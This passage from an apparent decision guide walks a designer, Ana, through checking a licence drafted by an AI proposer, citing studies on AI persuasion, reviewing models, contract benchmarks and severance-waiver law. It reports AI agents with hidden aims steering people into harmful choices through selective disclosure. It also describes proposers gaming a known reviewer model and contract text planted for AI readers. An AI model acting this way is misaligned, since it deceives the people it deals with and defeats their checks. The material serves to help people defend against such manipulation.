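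Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found that people made worse choices, at least by the researchers' standard, after talking to an agent with a hidden aim. They gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas with one good option and three harmful ones, and none of the participants' own money was at stake. In the financial dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option 61% of the time after talking to the agent with a hidden aim, compared with 28% for a neutral agent. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.)

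The experiment closest to Ana's situation is in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026). Each participant chose among three policy proposals, knowing only some of their effects, and could earn a dollar by picking the one that best fit values the researchers had assigned. The persuader knew all the effects and wanted a proposal that the participant would have rejected with full information. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 succeeded in 51% of trials when it couldn't see the participant's values and 66% when it could. Human persuaders succeeded in 34% and 35%, respectively.

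Given the facts they had heard, the participants almost never chose worse than a perfectly rational program would have, and they sometimes chose better. The persuaders won largely through what they chose to disclose. Some of the people they persuaded still did better than they would have with their first choice. The evidence is thin. Moore and colleagues kept only 184 of 413 trials, mainly because many participants had picked the wrong proposal before the conversation began.

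### Writing the deal out again

Ana can protect herself by valuing the deal from her own description of it. Before she sees a draft, she makes a form with the same lines for every option and fills in the column for her fallback. When the draft arrives, she fills in the column for the deal from the contract, without using the covering note.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 120, with a 49% chance | 100, with an 80% chance |
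| Worst result | 20, with a 9% chance | 0, with a 20% chance |
| Average | 90 | 80 |
| What Ana gives | Ten days of help and a three-year exclusive licence | The design itself |
| When the money comes | 60 at signing, the rest on approval | When the sale closes |

In the e-book experiment, neutral descriptions cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 26.8%, when random choice would have given about 20%. This supports the step only indirectly, because the researchers supplied the descriptions and Ana has to write her own. Shaheen Almashat and colleagues (2008) tested something closer to Ana's task with 102 students choosing between medical treatments. The usual framing effect disappeared among those who first listed each treatment's advantages and disadvantages.

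Writing down the fallback first gives Ana a number of her own to compare with the proposer's. In Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, the advantage of making the first offer disappeared when the other side focused on its own target price or on the first side's alternatives. Arguing against an anchor also weakens it. Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low figure. The two groups' valuations differed by about 1,000 marks, but by only about 350 when the experts first had to say what was wrong with the figure.

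Ana can still revise her 80%, but she should write down the new fact that justifies the change, such as a letter from the buyer's bank refusing a loan. A reminder that the sale is uncertain isn't enough, because her 80% already allows for that.

Labeling the offers "Option A" and "Option B" removes words like "win-win" and "guaranteed" and the name of whoever made each offer. Ana still knows which option came from Bruno's side, so she can ask herself whether she would sign the same contract if her outside buyer had proposed it. The evidence that this question helps is weaker, because the people in the nuclear survey were each told only one source and never had to disregard it.

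Ana can also write out the payments twice, once as gains from zero and once as losses from 120. If she would sign one version but not the other, she should go by the averages in her form. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir (2003) found that thinking harder about a single version didn't protect people from framing. But when each person saw both versions, those who enjoy thinking gave more consistent answers. A few minutes with the opposite wording are therefore likely to help Ana more than an extra hour with the proposer's wording.

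Waiting seems to help most with angry refusals. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011) studied a game in which one person proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People who had to answer immediately accepted fewer than 20% of low offers, but after a delay of about ten minutes they accepted 60% to 80%. An earlier experiment with an hour's delay found no such effect, so a pause is not reliable, although some consumer laws require one. A pause is even less likely to undo persuasion by an AI system. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that conversations with a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

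### What these steps leave in place

Rewriting a deal removes the proposer's adjectives, the proposer's ordering of the terms, and most of the effect of a frame or a decoy. It also weakens the effects of anchors and of distrust of a rival, but probably doesn't eliminate them. It doesn't supply facts that the proposer left out or correct those the proposer got wrong. If Ana copies an inflated 70% into her form, the average will be too high however plainly she writes it.

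The form also can't correct preferences that the proposer has already changed. In another of Moore and colleagues' experiments, people judged the proposals by their own values, which they had stated in a survey beforehand. The o3 model won 66% of trials, but a rational program with the same facts and the values from the survey would have agreed with it only 12% of the time. The survey may have measured those values badly, but the model may also have changed what people cared about. If the proposer's interview convinces Ana that seeing her name on the packaging is worth 20, she will enter 20, and every later step will use that number as her own valuation. Before the interview, she should put a value on each thing she expects to bargain over. If a value later changes, she should ask herself what she has learned since.

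## Using another AI to do the checking

Ana has read the licence, priced its terms, listed its conditions and copied it into her own form. A reviewing model could do much of this in minutes. This is an AI system, separate from the proposer, that a party uses to examine the proposal. Ana would then have to decide how much to trust its review.

### What to hand over

The reviewing model can read every clause, list the events that change a payment and recompute the averages under different forecasts. It can also look for evidence about the fallback, such as the outside buyer's published accounts. It can't supply Ana's values or her tolerance for risk. It can calculate that the licence leaves her with only 20 in 9% of cases and the outside sale leaves her with nothing in 20% of cases, but only Ana knows how well she could cope with either outcome.

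Models are good at applying fixed rules to figures. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared how well models and people check legal invoices against billing rules. The models were more accurate and 50 to 80 times faster. They cost at most 13 cents per invoice, while a person cost more than 4 dollars.

Ordinary software may do even better when someone can state the rule exactly. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a model found 11 of 27 planted defects, while fixed software checks found all 27 without a false alarm. The comparison favors the software, which presumably had checks for those kinds of defect. Still, Ana should have the reviewing model put the payments into a spreadsheet, where she can follow each step.

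### How much of a contract models catch

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test of legal work built by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. In one task, an AI agent reviews the documents for a fictional company purchase. The documents contain nine planted legal issues, including a licence that stops being exclusive if the company changes hands. The agent must meet all 57 criteria to complete the task, because a single missed issue could change the economics of the deal.

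In November 2026, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reported results on 120 private tasks from this benchmark. The top model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. Small failure rates add up quickly, so a model that independently met each of 57 criteria 96.3% of the time would meet all of them only about 12% of the time. Some famous models did much worse (Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5%), so Ana shouldn't choose a reviewer by its general reputation.

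The best model in May had completed 7.1%, according to Harvey's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026). Part of the rise may be because Harvey has removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet. Lawyers would miss some criteria too, so these figures don't show that a person would do better.

Older studies compared AI tools directly with lawyers and found close results. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (February 2025) reported that lawyers were better at marking up contracts, while AI tools were better at analysing documents and extracting data. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (September 2025) reported that the best AI tool produced reliable drafts 73.3% of the time and the best lawyer 70%.

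*Contract Intelligence* (De la Roche, 2025) compared lawyers with Harvey's own tool on more than 4,000 questions about contracts. The two scored similarly but made different mistakes. Lawyers made slips, such as swapping the buyer and the seller, while models made assumptions about documents they hadn't seen. Lawyers using the tool outscored either alone by at least 5%. Harvey has an interest in that result, but it is plausible because people more easily catch mistakes they wouldn't make themselves.

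### False alarms and wrong details

A high detection rate means little unless the false alarm rate is also known. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted faults in more than 7,500 contracts. On one large collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected over 90% of the faulty contracts, but only about 49% of the contracts it flagged were faulty. These figures imply that it also flagged roughly 95% of the sound contracts, so flagging every contract would have been about as useful.

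Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, had four models look for 41 types of clause in 510 commercial contracts.

| Model | Clauses it missed | Absent clauses it reported as present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% |

The models that missed fewer clauses invented more. Ana would spend only a few minutes looking for an invented clause, while a missed one could cost her 40, so she should prefer a reviewer that flags too much.

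Even when the models found the right clause, they got some detail wrong about half the time, for example by dropping an exception. They made such errors in 65% to 74% of clauses about amounts or duties, but in only 29% to 35% of clauses about dates. The grading standard was strict, and another AI system applied it without a human check, so the exact shares are uncertain. Ana still has good reason to read the clause itself rather than the model's summary.

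### Missing terms and distant contradictions

Models are much worse at detecting a missing fact than a wrong one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models compare clinical notes with consultation transcripts. Each test paired a sound note with a copy containing one planted error. The models gave the flawed copy a lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the method, when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact had been deleted. Guessing would give 50%. Doctors in an earlier study caught both kinds of error at about the same rate.

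*AbsenceBench* (2025) had already found this weakness in simpler texts. It suggested that language models miss deletions because they work by relating pieces of text to one another, and a deletion leaves no text to relate to.

Fox and colleagues found that rewording the question and taking votes helped little, but having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one did help. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the sound ones. So Ana should give the model her own list of questions, such as what Bruno owes if he never applies for approval, instead of asking whether anything is missing. For each question, the model should either quote the clause that answers it or report that there is none.

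An AI system that splits up a document has trouble finding contradictions between distant clauses. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted contradictions in four long documents, including a software licence in which one section capped a payment and another removed the cap. In a follow-up with Claude Opus 4.7 on two of the documents, a single agent that read everything found 87.5% of the contradictions. When five agents each read a part and the system merged their reports, it found 15%. Users often can't see whether a product splits documents up, so Ana should ask whether one model reads the whole licence at once.

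### Letting the model negotiate

The evidence on going further and letting the model choose or bargain for Ana is discouraging. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's simulated market for AI agents, buyers' agents strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. Even in the least biased case, GPT-4.1 took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A seller in such a market gains more by answering quickly than by offering good terms. If Ana has several drafts, she should have the model compare each one with her fallback in a separate conversation.

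Newer work has found other weaknesses. In *When Agents Meet*, a study for the software company Salesforce, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale. The agents identified the other side's priorities with over 70% accuracy but made poor use of them. When the researchers told sellers' agents what the buyers cared about most, the sellers got worse results and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that agents negotiating contracts did worse than a simple program that made concessions by a fixed rule, and that the agents left out useful contingencies.

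In another of Salesforce's experiments, agents said they had changed their minds in fewer than 0.2% of their messages, although separate probes showed that their choices had shifted. Ana should therefore keep her reviewing model from talking to the proposer. She should also give the final approval herself, which the employees in Project Deal couldn't do.

### Shared blind spots

A reviewer is useful only if it doesn't repeat the proposer's mistakes. Suppose each misreads one clause in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread one clause in a hundred. If the reviewer misreads half of the clauses the proposer misreads, both misread one clause in twenty. If both run on the same model, the rate could be nearly one in ten.

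*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models matched more often if they had the same developer, the same basic design or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so two excellent models may make the same mistakes even if they come from different developers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both gave with confidence. That sample was small enough that the overlap could be chance, and some of the answers may have been marked wrong because of faults in the answer key.

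Shared errors make voting less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. (Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so some agreement is inevitable.)

However, on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. This suggests that Ana could make better use of several reviewers by reading the licence clause herself wherever two of them disagree about it.

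### Weaker, interested or misled reviewers

A proposer that is much more capable than the reviewer may write terms whose effects the reviewer doesn't recognise. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues that AI systems of similar ability can deal with one another through incentives, verification and security, but that nobody yet knows how to oversee a more capable mind. Even the most capable reviewer can't value a payoff that no computer can calculate.

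A proposer of equal ability also has an advantage if it knows which reviewer Ana uses. It can run that model on thousands of drafts and send her one that gets a clean report, so the optimizer's curse applies to the reviewer's errors as well as hers. She should therefore keep her choice of reviewer private.

Ana should also know who pays for the reviewing model. A free one may come from Bruno, or from a platform that earns a fee whenever a deal closes. A contract can also contain text meant to influence an AI reader. Ana should make sure she can see everything the model is given, and treat any such text as a reason to stop dealing with whoever put it there.

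### Whether the check only moves the trust

This suggests that a reviewing model merely moves Ana's trust from the proposer to the reviewer. If she can't judge the licence well enough to catch the proposer's mistakes, she can't catch the reviewer's either, and using a third model to check the reviewer would raise the same problem.

The opposing view is that Ana doesn't need to trust a reviewer whose work she can confirm. It might take her hours to find the recall clause in a long contract, but once a model has quoted it, she can check the quote against the contract in a minute. That check works regardless of who built the model or what biases it has.

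Each view is right about some tasks. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in legal documents written with AI. A lawyer can find an error of commission, such as an invented citation, by checking the document against the record. An error of omission, such as a missed precedent, leaves nothing in the document to check, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the work.

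| What the reviewing model reports | How Ana can confirm it |
|---|---|
| A quoted clause | Find the same words in the contract |
| An average payoff | Redo the sum |
| A contradiction between two clauses | Read both clauses |
| The legal effect of a clause | Ask a lawyer about that clause alone |
| A 70% chance of approval | Nothing in the report confirms it, though the forecaster's long record may help |
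| No other clause reduces her payments | Repeat the whole search |

Ana can therefore make use of a reported fault even if she doesn't trust the reviewer, but a clean report is only as reliable as the reviewer. A bad reviewer can still hurt her, because false alarms waste her time and a clean report may lead her to read less carefully.

She can reduce what she must take on trust by getting commitments from Bruno. If he agrees that any deduction missing from the proposer's list has no effect, a deduction that both models overlooked can't cost her anything. If he guarantees part of the approval payment, a bad forecast costs her less. She then depends on Bruno's ability to pay and on the courts, but people have far more experience judging those than judging a new AI system.

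### Choosing and testing a reviewer

An easy first step is to use a model from a different supplier than the proposer's, though models from different suppliers share some errors, which limits how much this helps. Ana can also have two models argue opposite sides, one for signing and one for refusing, with a quotation for every claim. Yadav and Gurugubelli tested a related method, in which one role challenged each clause that a model had extracted and another defended it from the contract's text. The number of invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but errors about the content of real clauses only fell from 642 to 641. One model played all the roles, so the same misunderstandings affected both sides, which is why Ana should use models from two suppliers.

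She should also judge the quotations herself rather than leave the verdict to a third model. In Salesforce's simulations, adding a second agent that argued the opposite case roughly tripled the share of GPT-4o agents that became polarised, to 57.8%.

Ana can't confirm the claim that nothing else is wrong, but she can estimate how often the reviewer misses something. A fellow designer plants 20 faults in some old licences, such as a narrower definition, a deleted deadline or a deduction in an appendix. If the reviewer finds 17, its estimated miss rate is 3/20 = 15%, although with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%.

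If the reviewer then finds six real problems in Bruno's licence, those are probably about 85% of the total. That suggests about seven problems (6/0.85), so Ana should expect one more. If the miss rate were really 38%, she should expect nearly four more. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a reviewer that misses 14% of faults would still find all 20 about one time in twenty.

The designer should mix in some unaltered licences to measure false alarms, and the planted faults need to be as hard to find as real ones. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a test covers only the kinds of fault the tester has defined. It also describes an answer key that listed only one of the two faults in some test cases and so penalised correct findings. Training on known problems may not carry over to others. The Japanese legal model in *XLaw-JP-27B*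 (2026) was trained on 557 contract reviews covering 34 types of problem, but it found only 24% of the points that a lawyer-supervised committee had raised about a separate set of clauses.

With two reviewers, a party can make a rougher estimate of how many problems remain without planting any faults. Suppose one reviewer finds eight problems in the licence, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's eight, so it probably finds about half of all the problems, and its six suggest a total of 12. Together they have found ten, so about two remain. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same problems.

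## Deciding whether to accept, refuse or ask for changes

Suppose Ana's outside buyer sends her a letter from its bank approving a loan for the purchase. She raises her estimate of the chance that the sale will close from 80% to 95%, so her fallback is now worth 95. This is her second large correction, after the one for the recall clause, which cut the licence's value from 102 to 90. The table shows her margin with and without each correction.

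| | Sale 80% likely (fallback 80) | Sale 95% likely (fallback 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Licence without the recall clause (102) | 22 | 7 |
| Licence with the recall clause (90) | 10 | −5 |

Either correction alone leaves the licence with a positive margin, but together they take 27 off a margin of 22. Ana would have missed this if she had compared each finding with the original margin and dismissed it as too small to matter. She has to subtract each finding from the remaining margin. The break-even chance of approval has also risen to 78%, which is above even the proposer's forecast of 70%. She should refuse the licence as it stands or ask for changes.

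### How wide a margin has to be

Before the letter arrived, Ana's margin was 10. How much she could rely on that margin depended on how far off her estimates might be.

| Estimate | Typical error | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of approval | 10 points | 6 |
| 30% chance of a recall | 10 points | 4 |
| Her prices for the other terms | 3 | 3 |
| 80% chance that the outside sale closes | 15 points | 15 |

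If these errors are unrelated, the typical error in the margin is √(6² + 4² + 3² + 15²), or about 17. If they also follow a bell curve, the chance that the fallback is really better is 28%. With a margin of 40, it would be under 1%.

A 28% chance that signing is wrong does not justify refusing, because refusing has a 72% chance of being wrong. If Ana's estimates are right on average and she is risk-neutral, she does best by signing whenever the margin is positive, however small. A rule such as "sign only if the deal wins by 20" assumes the fallback is certain, but Ana's is less certain than the licence.

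She does need to correct for systematic errors. The 5% markdown, made because past licences disappointed her, would cut the margin to 5.5. If she also demanded a safety cushion, she would be counting the same doubt twice.

### When another check is worth its cost

The value of further checking is the chance that it reverses the decision, multiplied by the average loss avoided when it does. If the deal is estimated to beat the fallback by 10, with a typical error of 17, the fallback is actually better 28% of the time, by about 10 on average. Perfect answers to all of Ana's questions would therefore be worth about 2.9, or $2,900, and the imperfect answers she can actually get would be worth less.

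Suppose that before the letter, Ana thought there was a 50% chance that the bank had approved the loan. The sale was 95% likely to close if it had and 65% likely if it hadn't, which averages 80%. An accountant offers to find out whether the loan was approved for a fee of 1. If it was, Ana refuses the licence and gains 95 − 90 = 5. If it wasn't, she signs, as she would have done anyway. The answer is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to her, so she should pay the fee.

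Waiting may also put the deal at risk. If the accountant needs a week, and there is a 10% chance that Bruno withdraws in that time, Ana could be left with 80 instead of the 92.5 she would average with the accountant's answer. That risk lowers her expected result by 1.25. After the fee, she gains only 0.25 on average, so she might reasonably decide not to ask.

Before Ana found the recall clause, the accountant's answer could not have changed her decision, because a licence worth 102 beats even a fallback of 95. A search for hidden clauses would also have looked pointless if she expected them to lower the licence's value by no more than 12, because a licence worth 90 still beats a fallback of 80. Yet the two findings together reverse her decision, because 90 is less than 95. She should therefore ask which combination of plausible findings could make the licence worth less than her fallback,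 and start with the finding that is easiest to investigate. She can stop once no plausible combination could do so.

### Asking for changes

With her fallback at 95, Ana needs the licence to be worth at least 5 more. Several changes would achieve that.

| Change | Value of the licence to Ana |
|---|---|
| Bruno pays 6 more at signing | 96 |
| The licence caps deductions and refunds at 20 | 96 |
| Ana gets the design back if the regulator refuses, and can resell it for 30 | 99 |
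| Bruno drops the recall clause | 102 |

Merely replacing the approval payment with its average value at signing would not be enough, because the licence would still be worth 90.

Dropping the recall clause is worth 12 to Ana, and she needs only 5 to match her fallback, so she can offer Bruno up to 7 in return. If she takes 4 less at signing, the licence is worth 56 + 42 = 98 to her, which beats her fallback by 3.

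Bruno may say no, since he would expect to be 8 worse off if he shares her estimate of the chance of a recall. Ana could then ask him to limit the clause to faults in her design. If half the recalls come from faults in his factory, this change lowers the clause's average cost to her from 12 to 6 and makes the licence worth 96 to her. The change also gives Bruno a reason to prevent the faults he controls.

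A trial period helps with a different worry, such as whether Bruno will be tolerable to work with. But it protects Ana only if her fallback is still available when the trial ends. If she leaves after six months and her outside buyer has bought something else, she may get only 30 for the design.

If the current draft already beats her fallback, she should be careful how she asks for changes. In English and American contract law, a counter-offer normally ends the original offer. She can avoid this by asking whether Bruno would consider a change, and having him confirm that the current draft stays open in the meantime.

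### What refusals give away

Each time Ana refuses, the proposer learns something about her private preferences. Suppose a proposer working for Bruno knows only that her lowest acceptable price is between 60 and 124. If it always offers the middle of the remaining range, it will know her minimum to within 1 after six honest answers, and its next offer can be barely above that.

Refusals can also reveal how much a single term matters to a party. If Ana turns down the licence with the recall clause, then accepts it without the clause for 5 less, the proposer learns that avoiding the clause is worth more than 5 to her.

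Ana can reveal less about her preferences and fallback by asking for all her changes at once and agreeing to a small number of rounds. But the proposer can't fix a draft unless she says what is wrong with it. She can usually say "the recall clause covers faults I can't control" without revealing what her outside buyer has offered.

### Laws that protect the decision

Ana has to bargain for time and advice, but some employees get them by law. A company that dismisses someone often offers severance pay in return for a waiver, a promise not to sue. The employee has to compare the money with their fallback of keeping the right to sue, which is hard to value in the week they lose their job.

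In the United States, the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 sets conditions for waiving age-discrimination claims, which people aged 40 or over can bring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, explains them in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. In Britain, section 203 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids agreements to give up claims under the Act unless they meet conditions that include independent advice.

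| Rule | What it guards against | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| US: plain wording | Signing away a claim by misunderstanding | A clear waiver can still be a bad bargain |
| US: written advice to consult a lawyer | Deciding alone | The employer need not provide or pay for one |
| US: 21 days to consider | A rushed answer | 45 days in group layoffs; employees may choose to sign sooner |
| US: 7 days to revoke | Immediate regret | Nobody can waive it, but it ends before many facts emerge |
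| UK: independent advice | Giving up rights unknowingly | Not required for deals conciliated by Acas, the public conciliation service |

If an American employee has already filed an age-discrimination charge or lawsuit, a "reasonable" time to consider a settlement replaces the fixed periods. An employer may not get employees to sign early by threatening to withdraw the offer or by giving better terms to those who sign first. If the employer materially changes its final offer, the 21 days start again.

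In group layoffs, the employer must list the job titles and ages of the people it did and didn't select. This helps employees judge what their fallback is worth, because the list may show whether a discrimination claim would succeed.

An employer that breaks these rules can't rely on the waiver, and the employee can sue over age discrimination without first returning the money, though a court may deduct it from any award. The EEOC describes an IBM agreement in which one clause released age claims and another appeared to exempt them from a promise not to sue. When an employee asked what this meant, the company's lawyer declined to interpret it. The employee signed, took the money and sued, and a court held that the agreement was too unclear to enforce.

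The rules do not improve a bad fallback. In another of the EEOC's examples, a woman who supported her grandchildren argued that losing her job had left her no real choice but to sign for ten weeks' pay. The court ruled that financial need was not duress. People who are advised to see a lawyer may also be unable to get one. In a case before the Third Circuit, a US appeals court, a man named Wastak contacted three lawyers who could not or would not represent him, and signed anyway. Nine months later he learned that his employer had replaced him with someone 14 years younger.

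The British rule makes advice compulsory, and the adviser can't work for the employer. The agreement must name the adviser, who must have insurance or a professional indemnity covering losses from the advice. Only lawyers, certified union or advice-centre workers and a few others qualify, so a reviewing model could not fill the role. But Ana can ask similar questions about any review service she uses, including whether it has ties to Bruno and who pays if it makes a mistake.

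The compulsory advice has to cover the agreement's terms and effect, but it doesn't have to cover whether the employee should sign. Employers often pay for this advice, though Acas confirms that they don't have to. Sarah Russell, an MP and former employment solicitor, said these payments were too small to cover dealing with the agreements' confidentiality clauses (Legal Futures, *Settlement agreement legal fees part of NDA problem, MPs told*). A parliamentary committee wanted employers to pay for both advice and negotiation whether or not the employee signed (Legal Futures, *MPs urge legal regulators to take action over NDA misuse*). Paying in either case is sensible, because an adviser whose fee depends on a signature has a reason to recommend signing.

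There is little evidence about whether such rules lead to better decisions. The EEOC notes that most people who sign waivers never challenge them, which could mean that they judged well or that they never discovered a mistake. Acas recommends giving employees at least 10 days. Its code of practice, quoted in the Employment Tribunal's *Mr GJZ Hunter v French Duncan Wealth Management Ltd*, gives too little time as an example of undue pressure. But a 2023 review by the solicitors' regulator, cited in the UK government's consultation on confidentiality agreements, *Make Work Pay* (2026), found that negotiations had a "general sense of urgency" and that employers typically allowed seven days.

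Lawmakers are still extending these protections. New York's legislature has passed the No Severance Ultimatums Act, named in Littler's *New York Legislature Advances New Restrictions on Severance Agreements*. The act would give employees time to consider and time to revoke severance agreements that release claims, and in early November it was awaiting the governor's signature, according to WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026). The UK consultation proposed a 14-day right to withdraw from confidentiality agreements about harassment or discrimination. It also acknowledged that a worker who withdrew after a tribunal had cancelled its hearing might wait a year or more for a new date.

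Bruno might raise a similar objection if Ana asked for seven days to revoke, because he couldn't safely order materials during that time. The right could be valuable to Ana if the outside buyer's bank were due to decide on the loan that week, because she could sign, then revoke if the bank approved it. She would get the same 2.5 as from the accountant's answer, without the fee or the risk that Bruno withdrew while she waited. But she would have to keep her outside buyer interested until the week was over.

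### The procedure on one page

1. Before opening the draft, write down what refusal would bring, with a reason for each number.
2. Confirm that the text is complete, that nothing is binding before acceptance, and how long the offer stays open.
3. Price every payment and duty, and list the events that could stop, reduce or reverse each one.
4. Work out how wrong each important forecast would have to be to change the answer. If it is close, get evidence from someone other than the proposer.
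5. Value any formula that is too complex to calculate at the least it could pay.
6. Put the deal and the fallback into the same plain form, and have an independent reviewer look for missing conditions.
7. Correct for known biases, then subtract every finding from a single running margin.
8. Keep checking only while plausible findings could reverse the answer and the next inquiry is worth more than it costs.
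9. Accept if the margin is positive. Otherwise, ask for the cheapest change that would make it positive, and refuse if the other side won't agree.
10. Keep the fallback available until the deal is binding and any right to revoke it has expired. Keep the notes for longer.

Some signs of a faulty check appear early enough to act on, while others appear only after signing.

| When | Sign | Likely mistake |
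|---|---|---|
| Before | The fallback looks worse than it did before the proposal arrived, but no new fact explains why | The presentation changed the estimate |
| Before | Most of the margin comes from one of the proposer's numbers | Nobody has tested the forecast |
| Before | The party can't say what the worst result would be | It has missed a condition or can't value a term |
| Before | The other side wants an answer today and can't explain why | The deadline is a pressure tactic |
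| After | The other side relies on a term that isn't on the party's list | The search for conditions was incomplete |
| After | The other side knew an important fact before signing and kept it back | The party didn't ask, or got a false answer |
| After | Several deals in a row pay less than expected | The party's estimates lean towards signing |

A bad result alone doesn't show that the check failed. Ana should compare the result with the outcomes in her notes and look for a clause or fact that she could have found beforehand.

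If she finds that Bruno misled her, she should immediately check the deadline for bringing a claim. Wastak filed his discrimination charge 495 days after losing his job, but the law gave him 300 days from the date his claim arose.
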